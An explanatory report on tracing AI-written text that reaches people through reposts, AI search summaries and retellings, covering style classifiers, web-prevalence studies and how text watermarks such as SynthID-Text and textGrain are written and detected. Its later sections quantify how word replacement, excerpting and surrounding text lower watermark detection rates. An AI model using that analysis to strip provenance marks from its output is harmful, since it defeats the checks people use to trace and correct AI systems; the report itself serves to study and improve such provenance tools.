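# Tracing AI-generated text that reaches people through feeds, summaries and other people

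## How AI-written text reaches people indirectly, and what tracing it would require

The provenance of a text is the history of where it came from and who has changed it since. People who put a question to a chatbot know where the answer came from. But much of the text written by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reaches other people indirectly. People paste chatbot answers into forums and articles, AI search tools summarize those pages, other people repost the summaries, and some of the content ends up in spoken conversation, with no text left. Tracing means working back from the words a reader sees to the system that generated the first version. It matters to anyone who wants to correct a system that spreads errors, or to know whether five sources that agree all derive from one.

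### One answer, four steps

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot writes an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 English words. A token is the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. The person who asked for the answer posts it on a forum with one word in ten changed. An AI search tool answering someone else's query condenses the post to 60 words. Another person cuts those to 25 for a feed post, and a reader retells it to a friend.

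Pasting the chatbot's answer into the forum keeps about 270 of its 300 words but loses the chatbot's name, the question, the date and the account. The search tool then uses a second model to summarize the post in 60 words, which loses the original wording and most of the detail and caveats. The tool may show a link to the forum, so a careful reader could still go back one step. The feed post drops the link, and its 25 words come to only about 33 tokens, which is very little for any statistical test to work with. When the reader retells the claim to a friend, they use their own words, perhaps starting with "I saw somewhere that", so there is no AI-generated text left to test.

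An *intermediary* here is anything that passes the text on, whether a platform, an AI summariser or a person. The search tool is an unusual intermediary because it also generates text and has its own *provider* (the company or body that runs a system and holds its logs and any watermark keys). From that step on, two systems can reasonably be said to have written the text.

### Origin, exposure, influence

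A full trace from the chatbot to what the friend now believes needs three kinds of evidence. An *origin link* is evidence that a text, or the text it derives from, came from a particular system. An *exposure link* is evidence that a particular person saw or heard that text or a descendant of it. An *influence link* is evidence that the exposure changed what the person believes.

Origin, exposure and influence each need separate evidence. If the chatbot's provider searches its logs and finds the answer behind the forum post, that settles the origin but not whether anyone read the thread. Suppose instead that the social network's records show the 25-word post on the reader's screen, and someone traces the post back through the search tool to the forum. That establishes both origin and exposure, but the reader may have believed the claim for years or scrolled past unconvinced. Showing influence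 requires some comparison with what the reader would have believed without the post. The friend may also correctly report that the conversation changed her mind, while nobody can tell which AI system the claim came from, or whether it came from one.

### Three questions about origin

Tracing a text's origin can mean finding out whether an AI system wrote it, which system wrote it, or which conversation or account it came from. People often treat these as a single question and then misunderstand each other. A teacher marking an essay may need to know only whether AI wrote it. Anyone who wants a faulty system corrected has to know which system it was, and investigators trying to find out who ran a fraud have to identify the account.

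The chatbot generated the text of the forum post in one conversation on one account, and the text was then edited. The 60-word summary would be AI-generated no matter who wrote the forum post, since the search tool generates all its summaries. A positive test on the summary would be correct, but it would not show whether the chatbot was involved.

Three tools are meant to identify the system that generated a text, and some versions can also identify the conversation it came from. A *text watermark* is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices, set by a secret key and invisible to readers. *Signed metadata* is a cryptographically signed record of origin that travels with the content, so that changes can be detected. An *output registry* is a provider's searchable store of the texts its system generated, or of fingerprints of them. All three work only if the provider chose to mark, sign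 or record the text when its system generated it.

### Why a guess from style does not name a source

Style classifiers need no such cooperation, which is most of their appeal. A style classifier is a program that estimates from the wording alone whether an AI wrote a text, usually after training on large numbers of human and AI examples. Pangram, a commercial product, is the one that researchers use most in the studies below. Lately a general-purpose chatbot with the right prompt does about as well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, ran both kinds on some 36,000 documents from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by humans, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. (One of the authors works for Pangram Labs.)

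For an intact text of decent length, style is now good evidence of whether an AI wrote it. But the documents in that test averaged 751 words, and detection is harder on the open web. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tried Pangram on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written filler. Assuming all 105 were AI-written, it missed 31% of them. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that classifiers are weakest on short text. They excluded any page with under 500 characters of main text, or roughly 80 words, a cutoff that would rule out both the 60-word summary and the 25-word feed post.

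Visokay and colleagues also warn that a flag on one text supports a much narrower claim than "an AI wrote this". They cite the Caine Prize for African Writing, which put its winning story under review in October 2026, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial classifier flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denied using AI, and nobody had reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

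Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models by 11 companies and asked other models to name the company behind each text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each identified the company correctly for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the best accuracy for the other eight companies was 35%. Texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were usually mistaken for Claude's, and those by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

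A likely reason is distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) tested this directly with a classifier that could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini. Given texts from a Qwen model fine-tuned on GPT's outputs, the classifier attributed 93.6% of them to GPT. The test was a little unfair because Qwen was not an option, but no real list of candidates is complete either. In a case like this, the style points to the model that supplied the training text and doesn't identify the system that wrote the text or the provider who could correct it.

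Models from the same family are hard to tell apart for a similar reason. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier distinguished five well-known chatbots with 97.1% accuracy, but reached only 59.8% on four sizes of a single model family, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each response, so much of the signal must come from word choice. In the example, the search tool replaces most of the vocabulary, so even a perfect style classifier would attribute the 60 words to the search tool's model.

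Style is almost no help in tracing a text to the conversation or account that produced it. It can identify a person who has a distinctive style. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, without a list of candidates. But everyone who uses a chatbot gets text in much the same style, so nothing in the wording distinguishes the account used to request the 400 tokens from millions of others.

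### How much AI text people meet at second hand

Nearly everyone who has tried to measure this has used style classifiers. That is more defensible than it may sound, because a classifier with known error rates can give a decent estimate of the share of AI-written pages among a million, even when its result for any one page is unreliable.

Visokay and colleagues have the most careful estimate for the web. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They scored the pages with an open version of Pangram and, for pages with English text, a second classifier of a different type. They used pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, to measure how often the classifiers raised false alarms, and labelled test collections to measure how often they missed AI text. After correcting for both errors, they estimated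 that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and 32.8% of pages only in English.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports a much lower figure from the same archive, 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. The study used the same open classifier but reported the share of flagged pages without correcting for misses. The other study's 500-character minimum probably also accounts for some of the gap. The gap is large enough that quoting either number for English pages without the other would be rash. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Pew share rises to 35%. According to Pew's notes on method, however, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those are not a random subset.

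The share of pages with AI text also doesn't show how often people read it. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many well-linked sites link to them. In the highest-ranked group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages had AI text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest-ranked group of small businesses and personal sites. Someone who browses by following links would therefore encounter AI text less often than the 24% suggests.

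The pattern is the same in newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-written, but only 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000. Some of these researchers also work for Pangram Labs, but an independent check they cite found that Pangram wrongly flags 0.08% of human texts, far too few to explain the 9.1%. The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles and found that seven disclosed the use of AI, so readers of the other 193 were not told there was anything to trace.

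For social media posts, the figures are older and weaker. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote around 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. The study behind it, *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), reports a false alarm rate of 1.7% for its classifier on Reddit, so a good part of that 2.5% may be false alarms. Because the data end in July 2024, the estimate is also of little use for judging feeds in 2026.

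AI search tools can summarize text that another AI system wrote, such as a forum post. To measure how often they cite such text, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the 26,266 web sources that the answers cited. They could extract text from 19,154 sources, and Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The researchers treat the 16% as a lower bound because of how much AI-written text Pangram missed in their own trial. Answers with citations had nine on average, so if the AI-written sources were spread evenly, a typical answer would cite one or two of them.

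People read many of these summaries but seldom open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links ...* (2025) analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. Of 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary, with a median length of 67 words. Users clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages, though the true rate may be slightly higher because the researchers could match only the first three cited links. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) still found this difference after controlling for the type of query and each user's habits, but they note that browsing records cannot show that the summaries caused it.

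*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,065 US desktop users, recruited in January 2026, who installed a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries from a random group of them. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Agarwal and Sen put the drop at 39.8% in the online publication ProMarket. Summaries appeared on 42% of queries, more than double the 18% Pew found ten months earlier. Part of that difference is surely growth in how often Google shows summaries, but the two samples differ too much to say how large a part.

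People report clicking through to sources more often in surveys than browsing records show. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries, a third of those who see AI search answers said they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. The institute's 2026 survey, as reported by GIJN (the Global Investigative Journalism Network), found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7%, and that 42% of chatbot users always or often click through to the original. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* puts the figure at 4% because it counts all respondents in 27 markets, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. People who "often" click may still do so on a small fraction of searches, so the surveys and the browsing records do not necessarily contradict each other. But the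 records show one click per hundred visits, far fewer than people's answers suggest, and they deserve more weight on a question of habit.

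## How a text watermark is written and read

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The sky was", the model might give "grey" a 60% chance and "overcast" 40%, and a random number would decide between them. A text watermark uses a secret key to control some of that randomness. The text reads normally, but someone who has the key can check whether the words match the key's pattern more often than chance would explain.

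The watermark relies on pseudorandom numbers, which a program computes from a starting value called the seed. The numbers look random to anyone without the seed, but anyone who has it can reproduce them exactly. Providers have to hide only the seed to keep the watermark secret, as the blog post *Text Watermarking* (2026) points out, so they can publish the whole method.

### The red-green scheme

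*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the easiest watermark to follow. Before each new token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding token to make a seed. It uses the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The software then adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token and picks the next token as usual. Because the split changes with the preceding token, a word that is green after "was" may be red after "very", so a reader can't find the watermark by looking for words that appear unusually often.

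The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the question that the user asked. It goes through the text, rebuilds the split at each token and counts how many tokens are green. In a text by someone without the key, each token has a chance γ of being green, so a text of T tokens should have about γT green ones. The detector compares the actual count, g, with that expectation and divides by the standard deviation:

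z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose the green list holds half the vocabulary and 260 of the 400 tokens in the chatbot's answer are green. Unmarked text of that length would average 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so z = (260 − 200) / 10 = 6.0. Unmarked text would score that high about once in a billion times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4 as an example threshold, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

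In that answer, 65% of the tokens are green. If the share stays constant, z grows with the square root of the length. An unedited text with the same share would score 4.2 at 200 tokens, 2.7 at 80 tokens (the length of the search tool's summary) and 1.7 at 33 tokens (the length of the feed post). About one unmarked text in 23 would reach 1.7 by chance. A stricter version of the scheme bans red tokens altogether. It needs only 16 tokens, because 16 green out of 16 gives z = 4, but the model can never use the right word when that word is red.

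The bonus also has little effect when the model has no real choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two examples, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and the opening of a standard programming loop. In both, the first few tokens almost completely determine the rest, so a person and a model would write the same thing. Such text has low entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is, calculated as H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible tokens. Two equally likely words give one bit of entropy, while a word with 99% probability and a single alternative give about 0.08 bits.

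A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, the bonus raises the green word's chance from 50% to 88%. If the red word starts at 99%, the green word's chance rises only from 1% to 7%. A larger bonus would strengthen the watermark in predictable text, but only by making the model choose words that fit the context poorly more often.

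### Watermarks that keep the model's probabilities

The red-green scheme is biased because it changes how likely the model is to pick each token. Several later schemes are unbiased, meaning that each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, is exactly what the model gave it.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, presented one of these, the Gumbel-max scheme, in a 2023 talk. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1 for each token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the highest value of u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose "grey" has p = 0.6 and u = 0.5, while "overcast" has p = 0.4 and u = 0.8. Then "grey" scores 0.31 and "overcast" scores 0.57, so the software picks "overcast". With another key "grey" could win, and over all keys it wins exactly 60% of the time.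 This is because −ln(u)/p behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at rate p. The token with the highest score is the one whose alarm goes off first, which happens with probability p.

The detector looks up the u of each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − u). The sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in watermarked text, because tokens with a high u tend to be chosen when the watermark is written. "Overcast", for example, adds 1.61. A token with a probability close to 1 is chosen almost regardless of its u, so it adds barely more than 1 on average.

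A practical drawback of Gumbel-max is that the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time, because no randomness remains once the key and the preceding tokens are fixed.

SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, uses a method called tournament sampling. The software draws several candidate tokens, say eight, from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats. The key gives each token a pseudorandom 0 or 1 for each round. In the first round, the candidates compete in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and a coin flip settles ties. The four winners compete in pairs with new numbers, then the last two do the same, and the final winner goes into the text. The detector recomputes the numbers for the text's tokens and checks whether 1s make up more than the half expected by chance.

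A tournament of pairs is unbiased because both candidates are ordinary draws from the model, and each is equally likely to win when the key is unknown. It barely marks predictable text, because a match has no effect when both candidates are the same token. If two words are equally likely, the candidates differ half the time, and one round raises the share of winners with a 1 from 50% to 62.5%. If one word has a 99% probability, the candidates differ in about 2% of matches, and the share rises only to 50.5%.

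Anthropic has said that it uses the SynthID-Text technique for Claude. The tech writer John Gruber quotes much of the company's explanation in his August 2026 Daring Fireball post, *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, where he also makes the main case against watermarking (see below).

### textGrain and its entropy budget

OpenAI announced its own scheme, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. In Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* (2026), Xiang Li, a University of Pennsylvania statistician who co-wrote the technical report on textGrain, explains the idea behind it by comparing entropy, the model's unpredictability, to money. A developer decides how much of it to spend on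 the watermark, and the rest remains as ordinary variety between answers.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the mechanism in full. For each token it works as follows:

1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary at random into a number of blocks, B.
2. They also fill a table with pseudorandom numbers. The table has a row for each block and m columns, and the key and context select one of the columns at random.
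3. The software works out how strongly to tie blocks to columns. It favours combinations with high numbers in the table, under two constraints. Averaged over the columns, each block must keep the probability the model gave it, and the tie between blocks and columns must not exceed the budget.
4. It picks a block using the probabilities for the selected column, and then a token within that block in the model's own proportions.

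The budget in step 3 is βH, where H is the entropy of the next token and β is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. If π is the joint distribution of block and column, and π₀ is what it would be if the two were independent, the constraint is D(π ‖ π₀) ≤ βH, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. At β = 0 the key has no effect and the text is unmarked. Raising β strengthens the watermark but reduces the variety between answers to the same prompt. textGrain is unbiased for any β, because the first constraint preserves the block probabilities and step 4 preserves the proportions within each block.

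To read the watermark, the detector rebuilds the table, finds the number for each token's block in the selected column, and rescales it to a value Y between 0 and 1. It then adds up −ln(1 − Y), as for Gumbel-max. OpenAI's implementation scores each run of preceding tokens only the first time it occurs. Otherwise, a repeated phrase would reuse the same pseudorandom numbers, and the detector would count one coincidence several times.

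For unmarked text, the sum follows a known distribution, so the threshold for a given false positive rate is simple to calculate. With 400 scored tokens, the sum for unmarked text averages 400 with a standard deviation of 20, and about 1% of unmarked texts exceed 448. A watermarked text of that length must average 1.12 per token to reach that threshold. At 200 tokens it must average 1.17, so shorter passages need a stronger signal per token.

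Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also worked out how much harder the design makes detection. They measure the text's unpredictability as Δ, which is 1 minus the probability of the most likely token. For unedited text with n scored tokens and textGrain's default of a fixed number of columns, no test on these scores can work reliably unless nΔ² is large. For Gumbel-max, a large nΔ is roughly enough. If the text becomes half as unpredictable, a textGrain passage has to be four times as long to give the same evidence, and a Gumbel-max passage about twice as long.

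Keeping some variety between answers doesn't have to weaken detection this much. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed a toy scheme that is unbiased and has the same entropy budget, but is detectable in text where textGrain is not. They attribute textGrain's weaker detection to its small, fixed number of columns. Adding columns would recover some of the lost detectability but require more computation per token. OpenAI's simple sum would also miss some texts that a better test could find, and Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose one that uses the same scores. With the default settings, the sum can detect the watermark wherever any test on the scores can, but its error rate falls more slowly than the best possible as texts get longer.

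These mathematical results are about very long texts and don't include a detection rate for 400 tokens. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee have yet to publish the full proofs. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives no figures for that comparison. OpenAI's claim doesn't necessarily conflict with the mathematical results, because the disadvantage they describe shows up in highly predictable text, and much of what people ask a chatbot leaves it plenty of choice of words.

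### Detection rates on unedited text

OpenAI tested textGrain on answers to psychology questions from ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. These are OpenAI's own results, and outside researchers are only now able to apply for access to the detector.

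If every passage carried the same amount of signal per token, a detection rate of 80% at 200 tokens would imply about 98% at 400. The measured rate is slightly lower, at 95%, probably because extra length helps least with the more predictable passages. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports a rate of about 92% for unedited text in a separate test, also on 400-token ELI5 answers. So if the chatbot in the example used textGrain, the detector would probably miss 5% to 8% of unedited answers like this one.

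OpenAI published no results for passages under 200 tokens. The same rough calculation suggests that the detector would find about 37% of 80-token texts and 15% of 33-token texts if a watermarked system generated them at that length. The 60-word summary would meet that condition if the search tool used textGrain. But the summary might have no watermark, because the EU code of practice on marking AI content, which prompted these launches, does not require one on free-form text under 200 tokens.

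The detection rate depends as much on the false positive rate as on the length of the text, so the two rates should be reported together. A 1% false positive rate corresponds to a z threshold of about 2.3, much looser than the 4 used in the red-green example. By the same calculation, raising textGrain's threshold to 4 would cut its detection rate at 200 tokens from 80% to about 20%.

Subject matter also affects detection. OpenAI says detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, though Rijo found no percentages in the text of its announcement. Anthropic, as quoted by Daring Fireball, explains that after "2 + 2 =" there is one clearly best token, so the watermark has nothing to adjust. Anthropic says code generally carries less of a watermark for the same reason, except in places such as comments where the wording is free. When Claude lightly proofreads someone's draft, nearly all the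 words are the person's, and there may be too little watermark to detect.

Other schemes have the same difficulty. Qin, Tu and colleagues tuned eight watermarking methods in *EntroBench* and compared them on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. No method was reliably best, because the methods struggled to perform consistently across levels. A watermark's detection rate on psychology answers is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on recipes, legal clauses or sports results.

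### Watermarks that carry a number

All the schemes described so far are zero-bit watermarks, which are either present or absent. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message. If the message were an account or conversation number, the forum post could be traced to the conversation that produced it.

Carrying the extra information requires a longer text. In one simple design, each account has its own key, and the detector tests a text against every key. With a million accounts there are a million chances of a false match, so to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, each test has to be a million times stricter. That raises the required z from 2.3 to 5.6. At the 65% green share in the earlier example, an average text reaches 2.3 after about 60 tokens but needs about 350 to reach 5.6. Picking out one conversation among a billion would take about 500 tokens, which is longer than the chatbot's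 whole answer.

Another design writes the number into the text one bit at a time. A number that can distinguish a million accounts needs 20 bits, so each bit gets 20 of the 400 tokens. At a 65% green share, the detector would read each bit correctly about 91% of the time but get all 20 right in only 16% of texts. Error-correcting codes would help by adding redundant bits that let the detector repair mistakes, but those bits also need tokens.

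Researchers are trying to embed multi-bit messages with less loss of accuracy or text quality. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Long and colleagues, 2026) notes that most unbiased multi-bit schemes still borrow their design from zero-bit ones, for instance by encoding a single bit per token. It aims to fit several bytes (eight bits each) into a text without changing the model's average predictions. *QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) reports recovering messages more accurately than strong earlier schemes when a model continues web text or answers questions at length, with negligible effect on quality. Both are research methods, and nobody appears to have tested either with as many accounts as a large chatbot has.

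OpenAI left this information out of its watermark. According to Rijo, its detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, not the user, prompts or conversations. A detector could withhold a number that the text contained, but OpenAI also says that the watermark itself doesn't link a text to any person, organisation, account, prompt or conversation. *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reports this statement. Anthropic also describes its watermark as a way to check whether Claude probably generated a text. In the example, detecting a watermark in the forum post would identify the chatbot's provider, but finding the conversation would still require the provider's logs.

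### Whether watermarking makes writing worse

Gruber objects to watermarking in Daring Fireball on the grounds that word choice is the substance of writing. No two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so he wants a model to use the best word it can find at every point, limited only by time and computing cost. A watermark influences that choice for a reason that doesn't help the reader. If a chatbot writes that someone's favourite fruits are mango and bananas, Gruber can't tell whether it chose "bananas" over "pineapple" for the meaning or because of a secret key. He concludes that watermarking must make text worse "by definition", and that the only question is how much.

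For the red-green scheme, which is the one he describes, he is largely right. It makes some words more likely than the model rated them, and the stronger the watermark, the larger the change. But Anthropic uses the SynthID-Text technique, and the version that Google put into Gemini is unbiased. Without a watermark, the software wouldn't reliably choose the model's top-rated word either. It would draw at random, and would sometimes write "pineapple" when "bananas" had the higher probability. An unbiased watermark makes that draw with keyed numbers and leaves the odds where they were. Someone who wants the most probable word every time can turn the randomness off where the software allows it, and then an unbiased watermark has nothing to work with. (The most probable word isn't always the best one, either.)

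However, the guarantee holds only on average over all keys. If a provider keeps one key for a long time, the watermark will favour the same words whenever the same tokens precede them. Any single answer would look normal, but across millions of answers some phrases could become more common than they would be without the watermark. Gumbel-max's tendency to repeat its answers is an extreme case. textGrain's budget is meant to limit the loss of variety.

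In the largest test with real users, Google compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The watermarked responses had a thumbs-up rate 0.01% higher and a thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Gruber replies that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" instead of "pineapple", and that a model with mediocre prose has less to lose. His first point is a fair criticism of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users rate the whole answer and small losses of precision could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic also cites a controlled study in which people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. Side-by-side comparison is a better test of his claim, but the raters were still judging chatbot answers rather than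 prose that someone had written with care.

OpenAI ran its models on benchmarks with textGrain on and off and found little or no difference in the scores, according to Search Engine Journal. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make a model worse at its work, but benchmarks mostly check whether an answer is correct, so they are a weak test of style. The most useful test of style would be to have professional editors blindly compare long passages from a model that writes well, with and without the watermark.

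## How much editing, translation and paraphrase a watermark survives

OpenAI's 95% detection rate is for unedited 400-token passages. In the example, the person who posted the chatbot's answer first changed one word in ten. Someone comparing the two versions would call them the same text, but the watermark loses much more than a tenth of its strength because most watermarks tie each token to the tokens just before it.

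### Why one changed word damages several positions

For each position in a text, the detector computes pseudorandom numbers from the key and the h tokens before that position, known as the window. If someone replaces a token, the new one is green only by chance. The detector also computes the wrong numbers for the next h positions, because their windows now contain the new token. With h = 4, one replacement removes the watermark signal from five positions. The tokens at those positions are neither more nor less likely to be green than in unmarked text.

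The damage stops once the windows contain only original tokens again. Inserting or deleting a word does no lasting harm either, because the rest of the text shifts but each token still follows the same tokens as before.

A position keeps its signal only if its own token and all h tokens before it are original. If someone replaces a share r of the tokens at random, about (1 − r)^(h+1) of the signal survives. With h = 4, that is 59% when r is 0.10 and 24% when r is 0.25. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's text watermark, uses the same formula.

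The chatbot's answer had 260 green tokens out of 400, which gave a z-score of 6.0. The score falls in proportion to the surviving signal, to about 3.5 when one token in ten is replaced and 1.4 when one in four is. At a threshold of 2.33, which gives a 1% false positive rate, the detector would by this calculation still find about nine in ten such texts after the lighter edit and fewer than one in five after the heavier one.

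This simple model doesn't describe textGrain or any other commercial watermark. Real edits aren't random, and their placement strongly affects detection. If the person who posted the answer had rewritten 40 tokens in a row, only 44 positions would lose their signal and z would be about 5.3. Spreading the same 40 replacements evenly, one every ten tokens, would remove the signal from 200 positions and lower z to 3.0. Tokens also aren't quite words. A capital letter or a bold marker can change them, so pasting an answer into a plain-text forum may count as editing unless the detector allows for it.

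The length of the window makes a large difference to the result, as this table shows for the same 400-token answer:

| Window (h) | Signal left, 10% replaced | z | Signal left, 25% replaced | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5.4 | 75% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 81% | 4.9 | 56% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 59% | 3.5 | 24% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 31% | 1.9 | 4% | 0.3 |

Providers still have a reason to avoid very short windows. With h = 0, every position uses the same green list, so a reader with enough of the model's output might notice which words it favours.

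Sander and colleagues measured this trade-off on 200-token answers, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. After they replaced 12% of tokens at random, they could detect a version of their watermark with three-token windows in 58% of answers, and a version that combined windows of two and ten tokens in 31%. The mixed version can also be used to estimate how much of the text someone has changed, by comparing the two window lengths, because edits break long windows before short ones. Over 1,000 answers, the estimate averaged 11.6% when the true figure was 12%. For a single 200-token answer, they consider the estimate informative only up to about 5%.

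Edits also accumulate when several people pass a text on. If each person replaces a random tenth of the tokens and h = 4, the score falls from 6.0 to 3.5 after one person, 2.1 after two and 1.2 after three, even though more than 70% of the original tokens remain.

A longer text can make up for some of this. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee model edited text as a mixture in which a share ε of positions keeps the watermark and the rest have no connection to the key. Here n is again the number of scored tokens and Δ is the text's unpredictability. Reliable detection now requires nε²Δ² to be large for textGrain and nε²Δ to be large for Gumbel-max. Under either scheme, if ε halves, the text has to be four times as long to give the same evidence.

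### Excerpts and long threads

People may also quote part of an answer verbatim. An excerpt of 80 or 33 tokens scores slightly less than a complete text of the same length, because the windows for its first h tokens are incomplete. With h = 4, the score is 2.6 instead of 2.7 for 80 tokens, and 1.6 instead of 1.7 for 33 tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would find roughly 62% of the 80-token excerpts and 23% of the 33-token ones.

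Replacing tokens weakens a watermark more than cutting the same number of them. A quarter of the text still gives half the score. Replacing one token in ten at random, with h = 4, lowers the score as much as cutting about two-thirds of the text. With one token in four replaced, the whole 400-token answer gives only as much evidence as 23 unedited tokens.

The two losses multiply. An 80-token quotation from the edited forum post would have a z of about 1.6, and a 33-token quotation about 1.0. One unmarked text in six would reach 1.0 by chance. These figures overstate the likely scores for the 60-word summary and the 25-word feed post, since neither is a word-for-word quotation.

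Surrounding text also weakens the signal. Suppose the answer sits in a forum thread of 1,600 tokens, and someone runs the detector on the whole page. The unedited answer still has 60 extra green tokens, but the standard deviation doubles from 10 to 20, so it scores 3.0 and the edited answer about 1.8. A detector can search for the marked part instead. Sander and colleagues test overlapping stretches of several lengths and make the threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests. If the shortest stretches are 50 tokens, a thread of this size would need about 128 tests, which raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.8. The unedited answer would still exceed that threshold if one stretch lined up with it, but the version with one word in ten changed would usually fall just short.

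### What happens to textGrain

OpenAI tested textGrain by replacing words with synonyms, which is closer to how people edit than replacing tokens at random. The test used 400-token English passages answering ELI5 questions, with a false positive rate of 1%. Detection fell from about 92% to 66% when OpenAI replaced 10% of the words. It fell to 17% when OpenAI replaced up to 25%, according to Desmarais. Li, who co-wrote the textGrain report, says the reason is again that one changed word can disrupt the signal at several positions.

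If the chatbot in the example used textGrain, the detector would miss the forum post about a third of the time. The 17% is close to the simple model's result only by coincidence, because the model started with an answer that the detector would find almost every time, whereas textGrain missed 8% before the text was changed.

OpenAI hasn't released textGrain's code, so the nearest thing to an outside check is a test by Sander and colleagues at Meta, who wrote their own version from the technical report and used it with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 91% of unedited 200-token answers, 63% after 10% of the words were randomly replaced, and 24% after 20% were replaced. The 91% isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure for unedited text, because the model, length and threshold all differ, but the decline is similar. Meta has a competing product,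 TextSeal2, but it did little better in this test at the setting closest to textGrain's, falling from 92% to 64% and 27%. OpenAI's real settings may differ from the ones Meta guessed.

We can also check the simple formula against Meta's results, because Meta's watermark is known to use a three-token window. If every answer carried the same amount of signal, detection should have dropped to roughly 45% and 10%, but the measured rates were 63% and 24%. This is probably because the amount of signal varies between answers. Some leave the model so much choice of words that they can lose half their signal and still be detected, while others were barely detectable before editing. So the formula is a reasonable guide to how much signal an edit removes, but it overstates how many texts drop below the detection threshold.

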